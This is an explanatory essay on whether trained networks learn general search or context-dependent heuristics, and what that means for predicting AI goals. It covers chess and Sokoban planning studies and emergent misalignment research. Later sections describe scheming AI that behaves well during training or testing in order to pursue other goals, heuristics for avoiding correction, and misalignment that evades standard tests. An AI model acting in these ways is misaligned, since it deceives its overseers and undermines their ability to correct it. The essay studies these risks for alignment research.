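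In these experiments, networks forgot old features most when the features stayed active in a new task but no longer helped with it. A heuristic might also stay active without helping once a general mechanism had made it unnecessary, so superposition might not protect it for long. Forgetting was also worse when more parts of the network took input from the same layer, and when the network was deeper. Depth increased forgetting somewhat even when the tasks had no features in common.

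Masip and colleagues then trained an image model on five pairs of object types, one pair after another. The model forgot the earlier pairs mainly because their features weakened, not because the features overlapped more. In a second version of the experiment, the features overlapped more. So interference from superposition is one cause of forgetting, but removing it wouldn't necessarily preserve every old circuit.

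### Why general circuits might have the advantage

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, proposed nearly the opposite of the low-hanging fruit prior. A general circuit is useful on more examples, so more examples contribute to the gradient that strengthens it. Pope used this idea to explain the delayed generalization in grokking.

The effect could be large. Suppose a driving rule applies to one trip in a thousand, while a slight improvement to a general circuit helps on every trip, but only 1% as much as the rule does when it applies. Averaged over all trips, the general improvement reduces the loss ten times as much as the rule does. Gradient descent could therefore favor the general improvement, even though the rule is far more useful on the trips it covers.

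The general circuit has this advantage only if it is useful before it is complete. In parity, a partial solution does not help on average, so adding more examples does not produce a consistent training signal. The two hypotheses therefore differ mainly in their predictions about general mechanisms that can improve gradually. The low-hanging fruit prior does not rule out such a mechanism, and Pope's argument suggests that it could be among the first things a network learns.

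An answer to Hebbar's *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022) makes clear that Pope was not certain the hypothesis was correct. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since given it some support in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They argue that gradients shared by many examples lead language models to solutions that generalize, and that this helps explain how circuits emerge.

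Other experiments suggest that networks don't simply learn narrow circuits first and later replace them with a general one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had learned a reasoning task and memorized some wrong answers in the training data. The circuits for memorization appeared to contain the general circuits and build on them. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers can have a general reasoning circuit before they generalize fully, and further training gradually connects more memorized facts to it.

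### Can shallow circuits turn into a general one?

Readers of Pope's post disagreed about whether training can usually replace heuristics with a general mechanism if the heuristics form first. One compared a network to a piece of metal made of many small crystals. A single large crystal would have lower energy, but the small ones may never merge, because atoms would first have to leave stable positions. Similarly, removing a heuristic raises the loss if nothing has replaced it yet.

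The same reader pointed out that there are slow and fast ways to multiply large numbers, and that it is hard to see how small changes could turn a circuit for the slow method into one for the fast method without breaking it along the way. The opposing view was that a network has so many parameters that some small change will nearly always lower the loss. A network with both methods could also gradually shift from one to the other.

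Blending the methods avoids the barrier because, with the usual loss functions, a weighted average of two sets of outputs never has a higher loss than the worse of the two. But as the reader replied, the network must already have both methods to blend them, so this explains how training could discard the slow method but not how it could discover the fast one. The fast method also needs enough parameters of its own to develop without damaging the slow one.

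Even with a path available, the change from memorizing to generalizing may be slow. Another reply to Pope noted that a network that has memorized its training data has very small gradients, so it can't switch quickly even after it has found a general circuit. The reply proposed testing this by raising the learning rate a hundredfold once generalization had clearly begun. The rest of the change should then happen about a hundred times faster if small gradients were the main cause of the delay, though the speedup might be smaller if the network still had to combine many partial circuits in sequence.

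## Can a general-purpose optimizer use superposition too?

A general-purpose optimizer can also use superposition, mainly to store the knowledge it uses in its search. For example, a route planner that searches a map works better if it also stores the facts that the stadium road is slow on match days and that the iron bridge is usually the best way north. Each of these facts matters on few trips, so they can share neurons just like the rules in a bag of heuristics. Storing facts in fewer neurons might therefore improve a planner instead of replacing it with heuristics. The search procedure gains little from superposition because it runs on every trip.

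### Searching without trying every plan

John Wentworth's account of general-purpose search helps explain what a planner would store. In his account, the search solves smaller problems instead of trying out complete plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store needs enough free time, a convenient store, enough gas, and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. Wentworth suggests that people start by considering only the tightest constraint, which is often time. After picking a free hour, they add the other constraints back and choose a store near where they will be then.

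This method, called problem relaxation, can also generate heuristics. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the problem becomes easy, and its solution is a straight line to the exit. The length of that line is a rough guide to which corridor to try first. A network that could relax any problem would not need a separate rule of thumb for each one.

Stored heuristics are still useful to a planner because they tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, finding a free time slot first helps a busy person plan meetings, vacations and trips to the movies. A planner can also save the answers to subproblems that come up often, such as the best route from the station to the ring road.

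A search procedure can also be recursive, meaning that it calls itself on smaller problems, such as planning one leg of a long drive. Wentworth argues that recursion favors a procedure that accepts many goals over one with a single built-in goal, because the same procedure can then solve all the subproblems.

These arguments partly persuaded Ivan Vendrov, who had objected that search takes too much of a network's available computation. Vendrov agreed that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect optimizers something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses distance estimates to choose where to search next. Vendrov thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly.

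### Mixed designs

Game-playing programs have long combined search with heuristics. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a search function looks a few moves ahead and a heuristic evaluation function scores the resulting positions.

A reader of *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* asked why a network had to be either "pure search" or "no search", and expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum and that networks might already be doing this, but would not call the result very search-like if most of its performance came from other parts. For example, if an algorithm took five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters before giving its answer, those steps would contribute very little compared with whatever process chose the starting point.

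A mixed design can store many more rules if its search procedure has its own neurons and only the rules are in superposition. Suppose a planner's search consists of ten circuits that run on every trip, and each trip also uses up to four stored rules. All of these circuits, including the rules, are eight neurons wide. If they all share a layer of 4,096 neurons, up to 14 are active at once, and the formula for combining circuits gives a limit of about 1,340 circuits, including the ten for search. If the search has 80 of those neurons to itself, only the rules can interfere with one another, and the other 4,016 neurons can hold up to about 15,750 rules.

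A larger search procedure leaves less room for rules. If it needs 1,000 neurons of its own, the rest of the layer can hold 387 rules without sharing neurons, or at most about 9,360 with sharing. The stricter noise threshold from the experiment with hand-coded rotations would reduce the maximum with sharing to about 600.

How the planner searches also affects how many rules fit. If it examines five routes in parallel and each uses four different rules, 20 rules are active at once. With 80 neurons reserved for the search, the limit then falls from 15,750 rules to about 630, not many more than the 502 that would fit without sharing. Examining the routes one at a time keeps fewer rules active but takes more layers, and noise builds up across layers. In the construction for combining circuits, using ten times as many layers allows only about a tenth as many circuits at the same noise level, unless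 the network removes errors along the way. Heuristics that finish in a few layers avoid most of this buildup.

Superposition probably still helps a bag of heuristics more than a planner. A planner can compute many answers, so it needs fewer stored rules to cover the same trips, and a shortage of neurons would limit the bag of heuristics first. But each rule needs its own parameters in either design. In the earlier break-even example, a planner that also stored 300 rules would use fewer parameters than a bag of heuristics only if the bag held more than about 1,940 rules, up from 1,600 when the planner stored none.

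### Recursion in written reasoning

Recursion suits recurrent networks because other networks need a separate copy of the search circuits for each call. If a call takes three layers, a 30-layer network has room for only ten calls in a row.

Language models that reason in writing get around this limit by reading back their own output. Choosing a word may also remove some noise, because it replaces slightly inaccurate activations with one item from a fixed vocabulary, much as an error-correction layer rounds values to 0 or 1. Some noise can remain, because the model can still draw on activations from earlier words, and a wrong word can cause errors in everything that follows.

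Written reasoning therefore weakens Vendrov's point about recurrent networks, but it also makes a search procedure inside the network less necessary. The text can store candidate plans and intermediate results, so each pass through the network only has to suggest or judge the next step. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes systems that arrange written steps in a tree and explore it with standard search algorithms. The network in such a system could consist entirely of heuristics.

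Models also write out searches without being told to. *TsuGO* (2026) tested models on Go problems, giving them only the board, the side to play and the task. It then converted their written reasoning into search trees, which showed the models proposing moves, working through replies, judging positions and switching between branches. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used a similar method for another board game and concluded that the planning is shortsighted. These trees record only the moves a model mentions, so they can't show whether heuristics or a further search inside the network suggested those moves.

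### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead.

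The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct move. They focused on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one of the later layers, replacing that square's activations reduced the preference by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing any other square's activations had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the square where the first move would land.

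One attention head often carried information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, blocking this connection alone cut the probability of the correct move, for example from 50% to 18%. A probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

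This is strong evidence of look-ahead on difficult puzzles, but the experiments followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions. Vendrov had guessed that AlphaZero's similar chess network was probably not searching, but was unsure because the network learned to imitate the results of a tree search. Leela's network learned in the same way, so it may be unusually likely to look ahead.

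The network's final move does not always follow its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it found the solution in an earlier layer but ended up playing a different move. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers increasingly favored safe play. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, yet in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

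To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The preference for safety was therefore usually a mistake in these puzzles.

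Search and heuristics can thus exist in the same network and compete to determine its output. But the preference for safe play is a broad heuristic that seems to influence the network's choice of move in many positions. Like the look-ahead mechanism, it would therefore gain less from sharing neurons than a rarely used rule would.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

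The researchers used probes to read which way the network planned to push a box from each square. The network extended several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they were blocked or when it found a better route. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

They then tested whether the plans controlled the network's behavior. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the network plan the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of tests and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of a similar size had this effect in only 27.8% of the walking tests and 4.1% of the box-pushing tests.

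*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network had also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the planning algorithm to the weights. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, these numbers represent planned movements. The weights extend a path square by square. If the path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can form. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Clearing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%,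 compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

This is the clearest evidence here that training can produce a search procedure. Many of the path channels represent a single direction of movement and can be read without a probe. We would expect this if a mechanism that runs on every input gains little from sharing neurons. But Sokoban has few concepts to represent, so the network may have had enough neurons without sharing them. Suppressing weaker paths may also help remove noise, though the researchers did not test this.

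The network is still not a general-purpose optimizer. It can plan for many arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets. The experiments also didn't test whether it could generate new heuristics, an ability central to Wentworth's account.

The network's design makes search easier to learn because it applies the same weights to every square and runs them repeatedly. After training on 10 × 10 boards, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level once Taufeeque and colleagues had made the weights that extend paths 40% larger. This supports Vendrov's view that recurrence helps. But recurrence may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network.

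### Planning ahead in language models

Some language models choose a word before they write it, but the mechanisms seem to vary with the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines this kind of planning by two conditions. A representation of the later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and must also lead the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

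In a simple test, Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, "accountant". The smallest model always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for the planned word were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely when it was correct, and strengthening them corrected some of the models' mistakes.

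Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The rest of the second line also changed, but the new words led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did, so there was little sign of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" and wrote a line that led up to it.

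They conclude that models learn to plan piece by piece, with different circuits for different tasks, as each becomes worth learning. This is closer to a bag of planning heuristics than to a single planner. They also suggest that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct next word even after the model has made a mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, since the model then has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

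Evidence of planning can also be misleading. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in models from three families. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced these activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the last word of the first line and so could rhyme without using a plan stored at the line break.

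*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in a wider set of 23 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as planning. Choosing a rhyme in advance is much simpler than comparing several plans, and these experiments used models far less capable than the best available in late 2026.

### What solving hard problems reveals

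In 2026, AI models proved theorems that had been open for decades and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written, so it must do more than retrieve complete answers. Systems that succeed at many such tasks behave much like general-purpose optimizers, since they find working solutions to a wide range of problems.

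The search behind these achievements could happen inside the network, in the written reasoning, or in a program that runs the model many times and keeps the best results. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on 5% of its attempts, and a proof checker rejects the rest. A hundred independent attempts would produce at least one valid proof 99.4% of the time, even if the network used only heuristics on each attempt.

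Success at long tasks is ambiguous for the same reason. An agent can keep a plan in a file, test its work and try again after an error, so it may need only enough internal planning to choose the next step. To find out how much planning happens inside the network, researchers would have to alter its activations, as they did in the chess and Sokoban experiments. Failures are also hard to interpret from behavior alone. Leela's network sometimes found a checkmate in its earlier layers and then played a different move, so someone who saw only the move might have concluded that the network had not looked ahead.

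## What would this mean for predicting a trained system's goals?

If a trained system's behavior comes from many heuristics, knowing which single goal is simplest doesn't help much in predicting what it will do in a new situation. A forecaster would need to know which heuristics the situation activates and how conflicts between them are resolved. The best evidence against fully separate heuristics comes from experiments in which narrow training makes language models misbehave broadly. But that misbehavior depends heavily on context, so it doesn't show that the models have a single stored goal either.

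### Forecasts that assume one goal

Many forecasts of AI goals concern scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the argument that training favors schemers because their goals can be simpler. The argument uses Evan Hubinger's model of a system as a representation of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and a slot that holds a goal. In this model, only the goal differs between candidate systems, so the system with the simplest goal is the simplest overall.

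A trustworthy system must have a goal close to the one its developers wanted, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. For example, a system that wants to maximize hydrogen, and knows that its developers would change this goal if they noticed it, has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Many more goals could therefore produce a schemer than a trustworthy system, and some of them are probably simpler.

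Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to store concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The real saving is much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. Its world model already contains the concept, so its goal would need only a pointer to it. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an average pointer takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves no more than about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

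A saving in description length can be a small share of the model and still give a goal a large advantage. An idealized learner that halves a solution's starting probability for each extra bit would favor a goal that is 50 bits shorter by about a million billion to one. But this advantage is easy to cancel. Fifty bits is about 35 nats, so over a million training examples, an average loss 0.000035 nats higher would cancel it. Extra parameters would too, and Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need some to work out when to behave well and when to defect. The argument therefore requires a far more precise comparison of whole systems than anyone can make.

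If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a system trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen because that is the simplest goal available. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the path probably matters.

### Counting goals

A related argument relies on the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes its general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. On this argument, training should usually produce a schemer, because many more goals would lead to scheming than to the behavior developers want.

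Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The network could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining problems. Almost none of the functions that fit the 992 problems get even half of the others right, yet trained networks do generalize.

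Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training usually doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

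In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Many more settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one, so this count predicts that networks will generalize. The researcher Steven Byrnes added that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are then two versions of the same argument. A program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in its memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and there are many ways to fill in those bits.

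Another commenter gave the example of a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new levels. Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. An agent that understood its training could collect the coin in every level whatever its goal, so no choice of levels would reveal the goal.

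Counting all goals equally is therefore a mistake, and a weighted count is only as reliable as the measure of simplicity it uses. A weighted count may still be right about systems capable of scheming, but it assumes that a system has one goal that can vary independently of everything else.

### When simplicity does predict behavior

Simplicity is more useful when researchers already know the candidate solutions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a task in which a network decides whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts match. Researchers can tell which rule it learned only by testing it on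 the missing strings.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the learning coefficient to influence which rule networks learned. They measured how each training example affected the coefficients of networks that used each rule. They then added more examples of a kind that raised the coefficient for nesting but hardly changed it for counting. With the original data, 100 newly trained networks classified an average of 31% of the missing strings correctly, because most of them counted. With the new data, all 100 counted and the average fell to 0.4%. A second change, meant to favor nesting, raised the average to 50%, but it unexpectedly worked by making nesting more degenerate rather than by making counting less degenerate.

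This is good evidence that degeneracy can help predict generalization under ordinary training. But training on the original data produced either kind of network, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so a forecaster could only have estimated the probability of each. Wang and Murfet could also measure networks that had already learned each solution, and nobody has such examples for the possible goals of a future language model.

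*You Are What You Eat* applies the free energy formula to a choice between a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. If the aligned solution's coefficient is 1,000 higher and its average loss is 0.001 nats lower, the idealized learner would select the misaligned solution until it had seen about 17 million examples, even if the data described the intended behavior perfectly. But the formula compares whole solutions, which need not contain goals. The simplest solution that fits the data could be a bag of heuristics, and then it would be a mistake to ask which goal is simplest.

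### Motivations that depend on context

Belrose and Pope doubt that trained systems have a goal slot. They think a system learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that it may or may not be useful to describe the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a more detailed account of the same kind. When a system receives a reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to it. Over time, this produces "shards", groups of circuits that steer decisions towards a certain kind of outcome in situations like those where they formed. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting coins might acquire a shard that steers it towards any coin it sees but doesn't make it search for coins.

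Even an explicit objective may describe a system's behavior badly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They conclude that stronger search wouldn't make the planner pursue its objective in creative or dangerous ways. But someone who knew how the classifier scored plans could have predicted this choice. The example therefore gives more reason to doubt that an objective matches its label than to stop looking for objectives.

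The mazes with red doors show how the forecasts differ. Someone who assumes a single goal would ask whether "reach red things" or "reach doors" is simpler. Suppose the agent has one heuristic that adds 3 points to moves towards something red, and another that adds 2 points to moves towards a door. In training, both always favor the same moves. In a maze with blue doors and red windows, the agent goes to a window. If dim light halves its response to color, the window gets only 1.5 points and the agent goes to a door. Neither goal explains both choices, so a forecaster would need to know how strong each heuristic is and how the light affects it.

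Superposition complicates prediction by letting a network keep more heuristics for a new situation to activate. It also makes interference depend on which heuristics were active together in training. In toy models, features that rarely occurred together tended to share dimensions, so a new situation that activated both could cause unusually strong interference. Activating more circuits than usual would also increase interference. In the construction for combining circuits, increasing the number of active circuits tenfold roughly triples the false signals in inactive ones. These are inferences from very simple networks, but they suggest that some behavior in unfamiliar situations could be error with no motivation behind it.

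*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a reason to expect compact solutions to be more predictable. In its example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow fits these photos perfectly, but gets every photo with a yellow pixel wrong. A rule that ignores the pixel depends on fewer features and still works when the pixel is yellow.

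They proved a general version of this for rules that depend on only k of n features. With enough examples, every such rule that fits the training data will also work in a new setting, as long as the features it uses and the features the correct rule uses have the same distribution as before. The number of examples needed grows linearly with k but only logarithmically with n. A large bag of heuristics uses many features in total, even if few are active at once, so a change of setting is more likely to affect some of them. A search procedure that reads a detailed map may use just as many features, so the theorem's guarantee is stronger for solutions that use few features, whether or not they contain a goal.

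### Acting as if there were a goal

A bag of heuristics can still steer reliably towards an outcome. Suppose a route planner has a separate rule for each intersection, and each rule brings the driver a block closer to the destination 80% of the time and a block farther away otherwise. A driver who starts ten blocks away gains an average of 0.6 blocks per intersection and arrives after about 17 intersections. The planner also recovers from wrong turns, because another rule applies wherever the driver ends up. An observer who treated the planner as having a goal would correctly predict the arrival, though not the route.

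A system without a stored goal may still be unsafe. Heuristics for acquiring resources and avoiding correction could each be useful in many tasks, and together they could have much the same effect as a desire for power. Networks can also learn to plan, as the chess and Sokoban experiments showed, and context-dependent heuristics could determine what a planner aims for.

Behavior that depends on context may also be harder to test. Suppose a harmful heuristic is active on one input in a million and raises the loss by 5 nats each time. It adds only 0.000005 nats to the average loss, so training has little tendency to remove it. A test with 10,000 random inputs would miss it 99% of the time, and testers would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of activating it at least once. They could find it much faster if they guessed the right context. Even that might fail with a schemer, because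 it could behave well in any context that looked like a test.

### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence against separate heuristics is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they trained existing language models further on a small dataset of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. If a separate set of heuristics had handled each topic, this training should have affected only the models' code.

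Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other narrow datasets and in models with as few as 500 million parameters. It also appeared when they added a single rank-1 adapter, a small set of weights that reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, such an adapter has 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix. An addition this small can hardly alter thousands of unrelated heuristics one by one, so it probably acts through something they share.

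Other studies suggest what may cause emergent misalignment. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) found that training on different narrow datasets changed models' weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models were still harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) traced emergent misalignment to features that represent misaligned personas, or characters.

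Broad misalignment also seems easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The compression argument could explain this, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine also has to check the topic, which takes extra parameters.

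Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the general solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, looking for runs that fitted the training data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. The differences between runs were small and shrank as the researchers tested the models on more questions. Training kept producing broadly misaligned models, although this experiment used only one model and one dataset.

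But a broad change in behavior isn't necessarily a change of goal. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how evenly the misbehavior spreads, using 822 prompts from real users and 12 combinations of models and datasets. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The original models showed almost none of this pattern. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

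For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to act evil. The correlation between the harmfulness of their answers and distance averaged only −0.08 and varied widely between models. If fine-tuning had simply switched on a general evil persona, the two sets of results should have been more alike.

They also tested whether misaligned models share a single direction for misalignment. The directions in models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average overlap of 0.77. The overlap between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The similarity found in some earlier studies may have come partly from the format of the data, since the datasets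 with similar directions all consisted of advice or general chat. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average.

Even meaningless changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's answers. When Li and colleagues added random word fragments to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once. When responses were similar in length, the models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

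*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests can miss misalignment that appears in other contexts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

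In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples. These models could also pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

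One proposed explanation of emergent misalignment involves superposition. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) in which training on narrow data pushes a model towards harmful answers because the model's activations represent the data close to a harmful direction. This interference could give narrow training broad effects without any general mechanism.

Accidental overlap is probably not enough to make the side effects consistently harmful, though. Random directions in a wide layer barely overlap, and they are as likely to weaken each other as to strengthen each other. For consistent harm, the features for different kinds of harm would have to lie close together. That would suggest the network has learned what those harms have in common, which is a form of generality.

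These results are more consistent with heuristics that share features and respond to context than with one stored goal or thousands of independent rules. They are weaker evidence about how motivations first form, because the researchers started with finished models and deliberately trained them on harmful data.

### Can alignment research ignore interference?

Even if researchers had identified every feature in a network, superposition would make it harder to infer the network's motivations from the connections between features. Features that share neurons appear to be connected even when the connection does nothing useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these accidental connections *interference weights*.

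In the simplest example, a network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Tracing the path from every input feature to every output feature gives 10,000 effective weights. Only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful, and the other 9,900 are side effects, called interference weights. A second network, trained from a different random start, also had positive useful weights, but its interference weights were unrelated to those in the first.

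Useful weights and interference weights are harder to tell apart in more realistic networks, where they can be the same size. Researchers could remove each weight in turn and measure the effect on the loss, but 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than useful ones, but they aren't fully convinced. One reason to agree is that these accidental connections have unrelated effects, so they are unlikely to add up to a consistent motivation. Interference weights may matter more for security, because they are a suspected cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

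Rare heuristics make it riskier to ignore weights that look like interference. In one test, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real only if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. With a similar threshold in a language model, a rule that lowers the loss by 1 nat on one input in 100,000 would count as interference, even if it was the rule a safety researcher needed to find. During further training, gradient descent would also strengthen an accidental connection if its side effect happened to lower the loss on the new data.

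### Tests that could tell the difference

The table compares what three kinds of system would do when conditions change. The first two rows use the maze agent, and the others apply to any trained system.

| Change | One stored goal | Separate heuristics | Heuristics with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors are blue and windows are red | Same kind of target in every maze | Target depends on details such as the light | Target varies, but is similar in similar mazes |
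| The usual route is blocked | Finds another route | Gets stuck unless another rule applies | Finds another route if the shared parts are general enough |
| Further training on one narrow task | Behavior changes wherever the goal matters | Only that task changes | Similar tasks change most |
| Researchers alter one internal representation of the target | New target in every situation | New target in one kind of situation | New target in related situations |

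Behavior alone isn't always enough to distinguish these possibilities. A goal such as "reach red things in bright light and doors in dim light" would explain the agent's choice between the window and the door. Enough heuristics could also produce the same behavior as any goal on a fixed set of tests.

Altering the internal representation is more informative because it tests the supposed cause directly. Researchers could find an agent's representation of its target, replace it with a representation of something else, and put the agent in unfamiliar mazes with the usual routes blocked. If the agent has one stored goal, this change should make it find new routes to the new target in every maze. The Sokoban experiments were similar, but they altered the network's plan for a particular level rather than its goal. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model was a rough version of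 this test for language models. It increased misalignment, which is hard to explain if both models had acquired the same goal.

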